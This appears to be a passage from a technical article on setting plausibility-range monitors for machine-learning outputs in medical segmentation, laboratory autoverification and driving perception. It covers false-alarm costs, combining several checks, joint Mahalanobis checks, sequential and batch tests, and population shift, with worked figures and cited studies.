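The conventional lower edge of 76 g is the best choice only if a miss is about 29 times as bad as a false alarm. Few developers who use a 95% band will have checked whether that is true of their application.

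The best edge also moves when the monitored system improves. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms but only 0.1% of outlines fail, the edge drops from 87 to 67 g. The reference population hasn't changed, but a low mass is now less likely to mean a failure.

The edge also depends on the kind of failure. If faulty outlines leave out one-third of the organ instead of two-thirds, the edge for a failure rate of 1% and the same costs rises from 87 to 123 g. The monitor then flags 28% of correct outlines and still misses more than a quarter of the failures. Such a result suggests the developers should measure something other than mass.

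Reference data supply only *h*(*x*). To set the width of the band, developers also need an estimate of the failure rate, a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, and some knowledge of the values that failures produce. Medicine has the same difficulty. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* points out that limits for diagnosing a disease are harder to estimate than reference intervals because they require data from patients who have the disease. In *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel*, flags based on reference intervals missed 70% of cases of one blood-fat pattern. The intervals were wide compared with the decision limits in clinical guidelines, and a single guideline rule covered more of the cases.

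Developers who have no collection of real failures can start with plausible ones, such as outlines with a third or two-thirds of the organ removed, and see how far the best band edge moves. They can also weight errors differently by object class. Ferreira and colleagues note that missing a pedestrian crossing the road can be catastrophic, while mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change the vehicle's behaviour, so a monitor can reasonably have a narrow band for pedestrians and a wide one for street furniture.

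### From rates to workload

To judge whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable, developers need to multiply it by the number of checks. A car that tracks 20 objects at 10 frames a second makes 720,000 checks an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that produces 7,200 false flags an hour, or two every second. At the same rate, a hospital that outlines the liver on 200 scans a day would get two false flags a day, which would take ten minutes to review at five minutes each. The hospital could accept a rate of 5%, although checking many organs on each scan would produce more flags.

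No driver could respond to two flags a second, and the car's software could not sensibly brake for each one. Limiting the car to one false flag an hour would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 720,000, far lower than a few thousand reference values can support.

Developers can reduce the number of alarms by raising one only after several flags in a row. This delay may be acceptable because, as Kaakai and Raffi (2023) explain in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, one wrong output does not lead directly to a hazardous event in a system without single points of failure. An error that persists is more dangerous because another fault may occur while it lasts.

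How much it helps to wait for three flags in a row depends on the cause of the false alarms. If the cause is measurement noise that is random and independent from frame to frame, three in a row would occur less than once an hour. But if the cause is people who really are unusually tall, and each object stays in view for 10 seconds, the car meets 7,200 different objects an hour. Of these, 72 are outside the band, and the monitor flags each one in 100 consecutive frames, which makes 7,200 alarms. Grouping flags by object reduces the alarms to 72, but waiting for three flags doesn't remove any of those. It also delays each alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres.

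Too many alarms can make people stop paying attention, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used program that warns hospital staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an evaluation at a large academic hospital, the program raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its threshold involves the same trade-off as the width of a plausibility band, although it predicts a disease rather than checking a range. A stricter threshold would have reduced the alerts but missed even more patients, and a looser one would have done the reverse. The program separated patients with and without sepsis too poorly for any threshold to work well. These figures don't show how often staff ignored correct alerts.

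People can also lose concentration when problems are rare. Kaakai and Raffi describe a Renault factory where an inspector looks at pictures of welds, nearly all of which are good. Renault developed a classifier to help because the inspector's attention was likely to lapse. Kaakai and Raffi's monitor checks whether each picture is too dark, too bright or too blurred for the classifier. When an independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images, it caught 90 to 100% of the seriously degraded ones, with a precision of 68 to 79%. Kaakai and Raffi think there are still too many false alarms. The laboratory counted degraded images rather than wrong classifications, so the precision for classifier errors could be lower.

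### What happened when laboratories changed their ranges

The best available measurements of this trade-off come from systems that automatically release blood test results. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared three versions of such a system. Experts from 20 Chinese hospitals judged 20,996 reports by hand and decided to hold 1,808 (8.6%) for further checks. These held reports count as the failures in the table.

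| Version | Failures missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by experienced staff | 203 | 8,997 | 88.8% | 46.9% | 15.1% |
| Ranges from percentiles of past results | 412 | 4,780 | 77.2% | 24.9% | 22.6% |
| Percentile ranges and revised rules | 442 | 4,119 | 75.6% | 21.5% | 24.9% |

The staff had set strict ranges, and replacing them with percentiles nearly halved the false alarms but doubled the missed failures. The laboratories avoided 4,217 unnecessary reviews and missed 209 more failures, or about 20 avoided reviews for each additional miss. By the cost rule, the change was worthwhile only if missing one of these reports does less harm than 20 unnecessary reviews. Zhu and colleagues describe the new system as about as effective as the old one, which is generous given the fall in sensitivity. The false-alarm rate remained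 above 20% because every report has to pass many rules, even though Zhu and colleagues chose ranges so that each rule would generally stop fewer than 10% of reports.

*Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) applied three ranges to about two million results from one Turkish hospital. The system released 77% of results with the manufacturers' reference ranges, 83% with those ranges widened by the permitted measurement error, and 85% with the 2nd to 98th percentiles of the hospital's own results. For LDL cholesterol, the share rose from 42% with the reference range to 93% with the percentiles. These release rates show how much work each range saves, but not how many errors it lets through.

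Seven reviewers also judged 328 reports from that hospital, 73 of which the system had held. Individual reviewers would have held between 33 and 95 of the 328. One reviewer agreed with 25 of the system's 73 flags and another with 50, so the system's precision was 34% by the first reviewer's judgment and 68% by the second's. Developers who want to set a band by its precision therefore first need a definition of failure that reviewers apply consistently.

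A wider range can let through errors that nobody anticipated. Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, reports that another Turkish hospital widened the release ranges for electrolytes, such as sodium, by the permitted measurement error. During validation, staff noticed that the system was still releasing some results that had been slightly altered by unstable voltage and changes in the water supply. The laboratory went back to the plain reference intervals for these tests. The errors were small compared with the extra width, so only the narrower range could have caught them.

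Once in operation, the system released 71% of results without review, and the median time to a result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones. Çinpolat could not calculate how often the system released a wrong result, because nobody had compared its decisions with manual ones for all samples. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* includes a small check of this kind. During a trial, technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results that the paper's system had passed and found no errors, which is reassuring but compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%.

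### Two-level and one-sided bands

With a single band, the system has to respond the same way to every value outside it. Two nested bands let developers reserve the more drastic response for values that are almost certainly wrong. The system accepts values inside the inner band, sends values between the inner and outer limits to a person for review, and rejects values outside the outer band.

The cost rule extends to this case. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and always finds the truth, rejecting a correct outline costs 10 because someone has to redraw it, and missing a failure costs 100. If *q* is the probability that an outline is a failure, passing it costs 100*q* on average, reviewing it costs 1, and rejecting it costs 10(1 − *q*). Review is cheapest when *q* is between 1% and 90%. For the organ with two-thirds missing in 1% of outlines, this means rejecting outlines with masses below 41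 g and reviewing those from 41 to 87 g.

Out of 10,000 outlines, the system would reject 28 failures and one correct outline. It would send about 640 for review, about one in ten of them failures, and would miss six failures. Automatic rejection is safe here because about 97% of the rejected outlines would be failures. Rejecting everything below 87 g would discard nearly 600 correct outlines.

Zhu and colleagues use two ranges. The inner one runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile and the outer one from the 0.1th to the 99.9th. For the liver enzyme ALT, the inner range is 6 to 152 units per litre and the outer range is 2 to 1,159. A result outside either range goes to manual review, but the system applies the inner range only to patients with no earlier result. For other patients, it can compare the new result with the previous one, which is a better guide to what is normal for that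 patient.

Uncertainty about the band's edge is another reason to respond mildly near it. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* describes measurements within the confidence interval of a reference limit as somewhat indeterminate. With 120 reference values, the 90% confidence interval for the organ's lower edge of 76 g runs from about 69 to 83 g. An outline of 72 g is outside the calculated band, but a larger sample might give a band that includes it.

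Often only one side of the band matters. In the organ example, no failure produces a heavy outline, so the cost rule gives no upper edge. MedCalc's *Reference interval* explains that a one-sided interval puts the whole 5% at one end. For the organ, this raises the lower edge from 76 to 84 g and the sensitivity from 88% to 93%, with the same number of false alarms. Alternatively, the developers can keep the edge at 76 g and halve the false alarms. *Portable eye-tracking as a reliable assessment of oculomotor, cognitive and reaction time* applies the same reasoning to the time the eye takes to reach a target, because slow movements may indicate a problem but unusually fast ones probably do not. Çinpolat's laboratory automatically releases very low values of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, because healthy people are expected to have them.

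A one-sided band is a poor choice if the developers leave out an edge only because they have not yet seen failures on that side. A new version of the segmentation model might leak into neighbouring tissue, and a monitor without an upper edge would not flag the oversized outlines. The developers can instead keep both edges and divide the false alarms unequally, for example with 4% of correct outlines below the band and 1% above it.

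### Matching the response to the setting

The consequences of a false alarm depend on the response it triggers, so developers need to choose the response and the band's width together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other systems that act in the physical world, recommends specifying a threshold for each monitored condition, along with the required response, its deadline, and who is responsible for resolving the problem.

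Human review suits hospitals and laboratories, where a result can usually wait for minutes or hours. The reviewer needs to know why the system raised the flag. In Çinpolat's laboratory, the software sends each held result to a specialist together with the rule that stopped it. A segmentation monitor could similarly show the outline, its volume and the expected range, so the reviewer can tell a collapsed mask from a small organ.

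Holding a result can cause harm, because an extreme value may be an emergency. Rimac and colleagues recommend that staff manually check results in the critical range and report them to the doctor immediately. Similarly, if an organ outline shows a spleen several times its normal size, the measurement may be wrong or the patient may be seriously ill, and the scan should not wait at the end of a queue in either case.

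A vehicle has much less time. One option, mentioned by Ferreira and colleagues, is to measure only the doubtful part of the scene again with a higher-resolution sensor. This may be practical even if the sensor is too slow or uses too much energy to run constantly. The vehicle can also rely on a fallback sensor for the one fact it needs. If the camera reports a pedestrian four metres tall, LiDAR can still show that something solid is in the lane, and the vehicle can avoid it without knowing what it is.

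If the doubt remains, the vehicle can slow down or leave a larger gap. These cautious manoeuvres do little harm when the flag is false, so they can have a narrower band than emergency braking, which endangers the traffic behind. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise recommends scaling the response to the severity of the consequences and the physical margin that remains. Slight uncertainty may justify only another observation or a lower speed, while the loss of a critical sensor may require an immediate fallback. People react too slowly to prevent many collisions, so the fastest responses have to be automatic.

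A robot that is balancing, supporting a person or holding a hazardous object may do more harm by stopping than by finishing the movement or setting its load down. If a flag makes such a robot stop, a false alarm could cause harm, so the developers should either widen the band or choose a gentler response. They also have to decide when normal operation may resume. If a vehicle speeds up again as soon as one measurement falls back inside the band, a value close to the edge could make it brake and accelerate repeatedly.

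Whatever the immediate response, the system can store the flagged outputs for people to label later. Ferreira and colleagues note that such data can help retrain the model and test future systems. Developers can also use the labels to see which values failures produce, as they need this information for the cost rule. They should also store a random sample of unflagged outputs so that the collection includes missed failures.

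## Combining several checks and checking whole batches

Suppose a monitor checks twelve measurements of each organ outline, and each check has a band that flags 5% of correct outlines. If the checks are independent, a correct outline passes all twelve with probability 0.95¹², or 54%. The monitor therefore flags 46% of entirely correct outlines. To hold the total at 5%, each check can flag only

1 − 0.95^(1/12) = 0.43%

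of them. A simpler rule, *Bonferroni's correction*, divides the target by the number of checks. It gives 0.42% here and keeps the total at or below 5% even if the checks are not independent.

The correction makes every check less sensitive. For normally distributed values, the band's edges move from 1.96 to 2.86 standard deviations on either side of the mean. For the assumed organ with a median mass of 150 g, the mass band widens from 76–298 g to 55–408 g and catches 61% instead of 88% of the outlines that are missing two-thirds of the organ. Another check is therefore worth adding only if it catches enough failures that the others miss.

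Quantities measured on the same object are often correlated, so checks on them tend to raise false alarms on the same outputs. The table shows the share of correct outputs that at least one of twelve checks flags, assuming normally distributed values and the same correlation between every pair.

| Correlation | Each check flags 5% | Each check flags 0.43% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 3.9% |
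| 0.8 | 19% | 2.2% |

With strongly correlated quantities, the corrected bands are wider than they need to be. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Rank*, describe a way to recover the lost sensitivity. It extends the split conformal method to several checks:

1. For every check, calculate how unusual each of *n* correct reference outputs is.
2. Within each check, rank the outputs from the least unusual to the most unusual.
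3. For each output, keep only its highest rank in any check.
4. Sort these highest ranks and take the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where *α* is the target for the total false-alarm rate.
5. In each check, set the threshold at the score that has this rank.

With 1,000 reference outlines and a 5% target, the position is 951. If all twelve checks rank the outlines identically, the rank at that position is also 951, and each check can flag about 5% of outlines. If the checks are independent, the rank is about 996 and each check can flag only about 0.4%, as with Bonferroni's correction. Real data usually fall between these extremes, and the developers do not have to estimate correlations.

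The same problem arises with the edges of a bounding box. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that separate intervals for the coordinates give a much weaker guarantee for the whole box. With four 95% intervals, it is only 80%. A Bonferroni correction would restore the 95% guarantee but make the intervals too wide, because the coordinates describe the same object and tend to vary together.

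### Ordinary values in an implausible combination

Separate bands also miss some failures that a joint check would catch. Suppose the left and right kidneys each have a mean volume of 160 ml and a standard deviation of 30 ml, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. A model outlines a left kidney of 205 ml and a right kidney of 115 ml. Each volume is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and inside its 95% band, but people with one large kidney seldom have a small one.

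The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how unusual such a combination is. Its square is

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *x* is the list of measured values, *μ* the list of reference means, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together. For two quantities with *z*-scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and correlation *r*, this becomes

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*r* *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *r*²).

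If the values are jointly normal, *D*² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per quantity. A monitor that should flag 5% of correct outputs uses the 95th percentile as its threshold, which is 5.99 for two quantities and 21.03 for twelve. The two kidneys have *z*-scores of 1.5 and −1.5, so *D*² is 22.5, which only about 1 in 77,000 correct pairs would exceed. If both kidneys measured 223 ml, each would be outside its own band, but *D*² would be only 4.9 and the joint check would accept the pair, which is plausible for a large person.

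A band on the difference between the two volumes would also catch the first case, since its 90 ml difference is 4.7 times the usual standard deviation. Reviewers will find a difference in volume easier to interpret than a value of *D*². Either check would also flag an accurate outline of a kidney that disease has shrunk.

Medical researchers already use joint checks of this kind. *Normocalcemic Hyperparathyroidism* applies one to the logarithms of blood calcium and of parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium. Its threshold of 7.378 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated two blood tests for iron in healthy people. Separate 95% intervals flagged 9.5% of these people when the correlation between the tests was 0.3 and 7.8% when it was 0.8, while the joint check flagged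 about 5% in both cases. They also report sensitivities, but they used the joint check itself as the standard of truth, so these figures do not show that it finds more ill people.

Their simulation with skewed data is less convincing than it looks, because the simulated values were apparently uncorrelated. After a logarithmic transformation, the joint check again flagged about 5% of cases. But both values fell outside their separate intervals in only 0.2% of cases at every correlation setting, which is close to the rate expected for independent values.

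A joint check needs a larger reference population than a single band because developers must also estimate the covariances. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Test for Assessing Multivariate Normality* (2019) states that the chi-squared approximation is adequate when the sample size exceeds the number of quantities by more than 30. This rule applies to the distances of cases within the sample and is far too lenient for new outputs. With twelve quantities and 45 reference cases, a threshold of 21.03 would flag about 27% of new correct outputs instead of 5%. With 200 cases, it would still flag about 8%. Developers can avoid the approximation by calculating *D*² for a second set of correct outputs and using the split conformal method to set the threshold from those values.

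A joint check is also less sensitive than separate bands when a failure affects only one quantity. If a fault shifts one of twelve independent quantities by three standard deviations, separate bands with a total false-alarm rate of 5% catch it about 58% of the time. The joint check catches it about 45% of the time, because random variation in the other eleven quantities partly hides the shift.

### Separate and joint checks on organ outlines

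Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, compared the two approaches on outlines of 42 organs and other structures in the head and neck. These outlines help doctors keep radiation away from healthy tissue. They calculated 20 measurements of each outline's position, orientation, volume, shape and brightness on the CT scan. They then combined the measurements in three ways: the largest single *z*-score, the Mahalanobis distance, and an autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal values and reconstructs unusual ones poorly.

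They also added two simpler checks. One measured the gap or overlap between neighbouring organs, and the other counted the disconnected parts of an outline. The combined monitor raised a flag if any of its checks did.

| Method for the 20 measurements | Alone: sensitivity | Alone: false-alarm rate | With added checks: sensitivity | With added checks: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest *z*-score | 73% | 9.7% | 84% | 7.8% |
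| Mahalanobis distance | 86% | 16.3% | 89% | 9.3% |
| Autoencoder | 84% | 10.7% | 86% | 11.3% |

For the first two methods, the added checks raised sensitivity and lowered the false-alarm rate, which was possible because Brooks and colleagues chose new thresholds after adding them. The neighbour check flagged fewer than 2% of correct outlines, and in the validation data it found 15 of the 34 errors that all three methods had missed. However, it only shows that two outlines do not fit together, so a reviewer has to inspect both.

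The test set contained only 37 faulty outlines, so the difference between 84% and 89% is just two outlines and does not show which method is best. Also, a medical physicist created the errors by editing good outlines, and a segmentation model's own errors may be harder to find. The false-alarm result is clearer. With the Mahalanobis distance, the combined monitor flagged 186 correct outlines in 49 patients, or almost four per patient. At that rate, which looks moderate for a single outline, nearly every patient's scan needs a review.

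### Learned scores and ranking

A monitor can also combine quantities into a score and rank the outputs, so that reviewers start with the most suspicious ones. Kang and colleagues did this in 2022 with Fixy. Previously, engineers wrote assertions by hand, such as a rule that a car should not vanish and reappear between frames, and had to decide how serious each violation was. With Fixy's *learned observation assertions*, engineers specify only a quantity, such as box volume or speed, in a few lines of code, and Fixy learns its usual values for each object class from existing labels.

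It does this with a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small smooth bump on every reference value and adds the bumps together. The curve is high where values are common and low where they are rare. Unlike a band, it can give a low score to a value in the middle of the range, such as a truck volume between those of two common truck types.

Fixy scores a *track*, the series of detections of one object over time, by averaging the logarithms of these values. In the worked example from Kang and colleagues, a model detects a truck in two consecutive frames, with box volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 m/s. The curves give 0.37 and 0.39 for the volumes and 0.21 for the speed, so the score is

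(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17.

Taking the average makes long and short tracks comparable. The score has no fixed threshold and is only useful for ranking.

The task determines which end of the ranking matters. Fixy finds objects that human labellers missed by looking for plausible tracks that a model detected but no person labelled. To find the model's errors, it subtracts each value from 1 before taking logarithms, which moves implausible tracks to the top.

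In one 15-second scene with 24 unlabelled objects, Fixy found 18 by listing the ten highest-ranked tracks for each class. On a public Lyft dataset, 69% of Fixy's top ten candidates were real labelling errors, compared with 32% for a hand-written assertion with candidates in random order and 39% with candidates sorted by the model's confidence. Fixy's advantage was much smaller on Kang and colleagues' internal data, at 76% against 71% for the assertion sorted by confidence.

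The search for model errors is closer to what a plausibility-range monitor does. Kang and colleagues first removed the errors that three hand-written assertions could find. Of Fixy's top ten candidates in each of five Lyft scenes, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% for *uncertainty sampling*, which selects predictions near a confidence threshold. The model was as much as 95% confident in some of the errors. This is good evidence that implausible values reveal confident mistakes, but it comes from at most 50 candidates and does not show how many errors Fixy missed. A ranking also puts some outputs at the top even when all of them are correct, so a monitor that must act without a reviewer still needs a threshold.

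Kang and colleagues acknowledge that Fixy treats the quantities as independent, so it cannot detect when two values are each ordinary but implausible together, as in the kidney example. Some later checks, such as the radar check by Engert and colleagues, use several quantities at once.

The labels from which such systems learn may also be wrong. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found boxes misplaced by up to 2.5 metres in widely used driving datasets. A LiDAR scan records different parts of a scene at slightly different moments, and the errors were largest for fast-moving objects. Speeds calculated from such boxes could also be wrong, and a density estimate would learn the wrong speeds as normal.

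### Evidence from successive frames

In video, a monitor can combine checks of the same object over time. Real measurements vary both because of noise and because people differ in height. Waiting for three flags in a row, as in the earlier car example, removes false alarms caused by independent noise, but not those caused by people who really are unusually tall.

Suppose the band flags 1% of correct detections, and 90% of the variance in measured height comes from real differences between people and 10% from noise that changes with every frame. The correlation between two frames of the same person is then 0.9, and the probability of three flags in a row is about 0.36%, or 1 in 280. Requiring three flags in a row therefore removes fewer than two-thirds of the false alarms, whereas it would remove practically all of them if the frames were independent.

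A standard formula shows how little the extra frames contribute. For estimating a mean, *n* values with correlation *ρ* between every pair are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent values. Thirty frames with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1.

Successive frames are more useful for checking changes, because the object's own peculiarities cancel out. A tall pedestrian remains equally tall, while a box that doubles in height between frames is probably wrong. *MotionSync* (2026) uses this principle to decide whether a new detection belongs to an existing track. It rejects the match if the object's size would change by too large a proportion, or if its acceleration would exceed a limit for its class. The implied acceleration is

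2*d* / *t*²,

where *d* is the distance between the predicted and detected positions and *t* the time between frames. A difference of 1 metre implies an impossible 200 m/s² at ten frames a second, but only 8 m/s² at two frames a second, which is hard braking. A limit in metres would therefore be wrong as soon as the frame rate changed. *MotionSync* also sets a minimum for the size by which it divides, since a track with almost no size would otherwise make every later detection look like an enormous change.

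Other rules use the expected pattern of movement. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor for objects in periodic motion, such as parts on a production line. It learns where a box is likely to be at each moment and discards detections elsewhere.

Using more frames helps some learned monitors only slightly. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) trains a monitor to recognise missed objects from the inner layers of a LiDAR detector, which is a different method from a range check. Using one frame, the monitor had a 0.686 probability of ranking a random frame with a missed object above a random frame without one. Using four frames raised this to 0.704, where 0.5 is chance. At 95% sensitivity, the false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 76%, which is still far too high for most uses.

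A *sequential test* can accumulate evidence over time without assuming that frames are independent. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, developed one for programs that follow an object through a video. In each frame *t*, the test takes a quality score *M*ₜ between 0 and 1 and updates a running total:

*X*ₜ = *X*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*ₜ(*ε* − *M*ₜ)), starting from *X*₀ = 1.

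Here *ε* is the lowest acceptable quality, and *λ*ₜ, which depends only on earlier frames, determines how strongly the test reacts. The test raises an alarm when *X* reaches 10, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the video at or below 10%. This guarantee requires only that, while tracking works, the expected quality given everything seen so far is at least *ε*. With *ε* = 0.55, *λ* = 0.9 and a quality of 0.3, *X* grows by 22.5% per frame and reaches 10 after 12 frames.

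Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested two trackers on 50 videos from each of four datasets. The false-alarm rate stayed below 10% throughout, and the average delay ranged from 21 to 178 frames. The longest delays, 3.4 to 5.9 seconds, occurred in a dataset with many slow-moving objects. These results used quality scores calculated from human-drawn boxes, which are not available when a tracker is deployed. When the test used the tracker's own confidence instead, it could miss failures. In one video, a confidence measure stayed high after the tracker lost a sheep, and the test never raised an alarm.

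A plausibility-range monitor could set *M*ₜ to 1 for a value inside the band and 0 for a value outside it. With *λ* at the highest value the method permits, *X* would be multiplied by 1.5 in every frame showing an unusually tall pedestrian, causing an alarm after six frames. The alarm would correctly indicate that the height is persistently outside the band, but the detection would still be correct.

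### Small errors that appear only in batches

Suppose a software update makes every liver outline 3% too small. With the assumed mean volume of 1,500 ml and standard deviation of 300 ml, the average loss is 45 ml. No band for single outputs can reveal this error, because almost every outline still has an ordinary volume. The share outside a 95% band rises only from 5% to 5.3%.

The mean of many outlines varies much less than a single volume. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, or 9.5 ml for 1,000 outlines. In 99% of batches of that size, the mean of correct outlines lies within 24 ml of 1,500 ml, and a loss of 45 ml pushes it outside this range about 98% of the time. To detect a shift *δ* with 90% probability and a false-alarm rate of 1% per batch, developers need about

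*n* = ((2.58 + 1.28) × SD / *δ*)²

independent outputs.

| Systematic loss of volume | Correct-size band flags | Outlines needed for a batch check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | – |
| 1% (15 ml) | 5.03% | about 5,950 |
| 3% (45 ml) | 5.3% | about 660 |
| 10% (150 ml) | 7.9% | 60 |

A hospital that outlines 200 livers a day would need just over three days to collect enough cases to detect the 3% error, and a month for the 1% error.

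These numbers hold only if the developers know the reference mean exactly. If they estimated it from 120 people, its standard error is 27 ml, and the limits for a batch of 1,000 have to widen from 24 to 75 ml on either side. The check would then detect the 3% error only about 15% of the time. A reference population large enough to set a band for single outputs can therefore be much too small for a batch check.

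A different mix of patients can also shift the mean. With the earlier assumed means of 1,650 ml for men and 1,350 ml for women, raising the share of women from 50% to 65% lowers the average by 45 ml. Averaging *z*-scores adjusted for age and sex removes this cause, but other changes in what the system measures can still shift the mean, such as longer cars in a new country.

Batch checks also work for class labels. If a class should make up a share *p* of the outputs, its share in 99% of batches lies within about

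*p* ± 2.58 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a class expected to make up 5% of outputs, this gives a band of 3.2% to 6.8% in a batch of 1,000. The check can also reveal missed objects. If pedestrians normally make up 5% of detections and the detector starts to miss 40% of them, their share falls to about 3.1%, and a batch of 1,000 has a roughly 60% chance of falling outside the band. Detecting smaller changes takes many more outputs, about 7,500 for a rise from 5% to 6%.

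Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, found similar checks in seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly from banking and online retail. Six groups tracked statistics of their models' predictions, but only two had written down what the class rate should be. One example was a rule that the positive rate stay between 4% and 6%. If the true rate is 5%, a batch of 1,000 would break this rule about 15% of the time by chance, and developers would need about 3,150 outputs per batch to reduce that to 1%. One team expected about 5% and regarded a jump to 20%, which would be visible in a batch of 100, as a clear sign that something was wrong with either the population or the model.

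Another team had too many false alarms and began to respond only when several signals, such as the share of missing input values and the distribution of predictions, changed together. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses any fault that affects only one signal.

The outputs in a batch must be roughly independent for these calculations to hold. A thousand detections of 50 tracked cars provide only about 50 independent class labels. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues are unusual in calculating the batch size for their monitor, which compares the distribution of recent data with that of the training data. Their power analysis gave a batch size of 91 samples. They increased this to 120 and collected the samples as consecutive frames over four seconds of simulated driving. Frames so close together carry much less information than 120 independent samples, so the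 monitor's real power is probably lower than planned. They also counted a batch as a failure only if the classifier was wrong on every frame, which makes failures easier to detect.

False alarms from batch checks add up, as they do with checks on single outputs. A hospital that tests the mean volumes of 20 organs every day, with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, should expect a false alarm about every five days. A batch flag does not show which outputs are faulty, so the usual response is to look for a common cause, such as a new software version, a changed scanner setting or a different group of patients.

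## What happens when the monitored cases differ from the reference population

Under a population mismatch, the false-alarm rate can differ from the one the developers intended, and a short formula shows by how much.

Suppose the reference values are normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the band is *μ* ± *zσ*. Correct outputs in the operating population are also normal, but their mean is *d* standard deviations higher and their spread is *r* times as large. The upper edge of the band then lies (*z* − *d*)*σ* above the new mean, which is (*z* − *d*)/*r* of the new standard deviations. The lower edge lies at (−*z* − *d*)/*r*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, then

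false-alarm rate = 1 − [Φ((*z* − *d*)/*r*) − Φ((−*z* − *d*)/*r*)].

| Change in the operating population | 95% band (*z* = 1.96) | 99% band (*z* = 2.58) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Mean shifts by 0.5 SD | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Mean shifts by 1 SD | 17% | 5.8% |
| Mean shifts by 2 SD | 52% | 28% |
| Spread grows by half | 19% | 8.6% |
| Mean shifts by 1 SD and spread grows by half | 29% | 16% |
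| Spread shrinks by a fifth | 1.4% | 0.1% |

A small shift in the mean has little effect on the false alarm rate because it adds false alarms at one edge of the band and removes some at the other. A larger spread adds them at both edges. If the spread grows by 10%, a 95% band flags 7.5% of correct outputs instead of 5%, about as many as after a shift of nearly half a standard deviation.

A shift in the monitored cases raises the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the band was designed to flag rarely. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a false-alarm rate of 5% by 3.4, a rate of 1% by almost 6, and one of 0.1% by about 11.

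The mismatch also changes how many failures the monitor catches. The assumed liver band from earlier sections, 912 to 2,088 ml, catches 71% of outlines that are missing 750 ml. At a hospital where livers average 1,800 ml instead of 1,500, the false-alarm rate rises to 17%. Sensitivity falls to 32%, because a large liver with 750 ml missing often has the same measured volume as an ordinary small one. If 1% of outlines have this fault, precision drops from 13% to 2%. Where livers average 1,200 ml, the false-alarm rate is also 17%, but sensitivity rises to 94%.

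### A healthy-adult band on cancer patients

Yamamoto's CT study compared organ masses estimated from patients' scans with those of a healthy reference adult. The 40 abdominal scans came from public cancer imaging collections, ten from each of four scanner manufacturers. TotalSegmentator, a freely available network that outlines organs on CT, outlined up to twelve organs per scan. The software then estimated each organ's mass by converting each voxel's brightness into a density. The reference masses came from Publication 89 of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP).

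The published comparison covers five solid organs and leaves out any that the edge of the scan cut off.

| Organ | Outlines | Median estimated mass | Ratio to ICRP reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 34 | 1,901 g | 1.06 |
| Spleen | 38 | 259 g | 1.72 |
| Left kidney | 34 | 179 g | 1.15 |
| Right kidney | 35 | 182 g | 1.17 |
| Pancreas | 36 | 86 g | 0.61 |

The mass check raised 15 flags. One caught a clear failure, a left kidney with an estimated mass of 4.3 g. The scan included the whole kidney, and no adult kidney is that small. The largest spleen, described in the first section, was accurately outlined and came from a patient with kidney cancer. Its mass was 671 g, 4.5 times the reference. Yamamoto also reviewed the next three largest spleens slice by slice, at 3.1 to 3.7 times the reference. Their outlines followed the edge of the organ without leaking into its neighbours, and their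 densities were normal for spleen tissue, so the excess mass came from volume and not from the density calculation. Spleens are often enlarged in cancer patients, and the band had flagged real anatomy, as Yamamoto expected.

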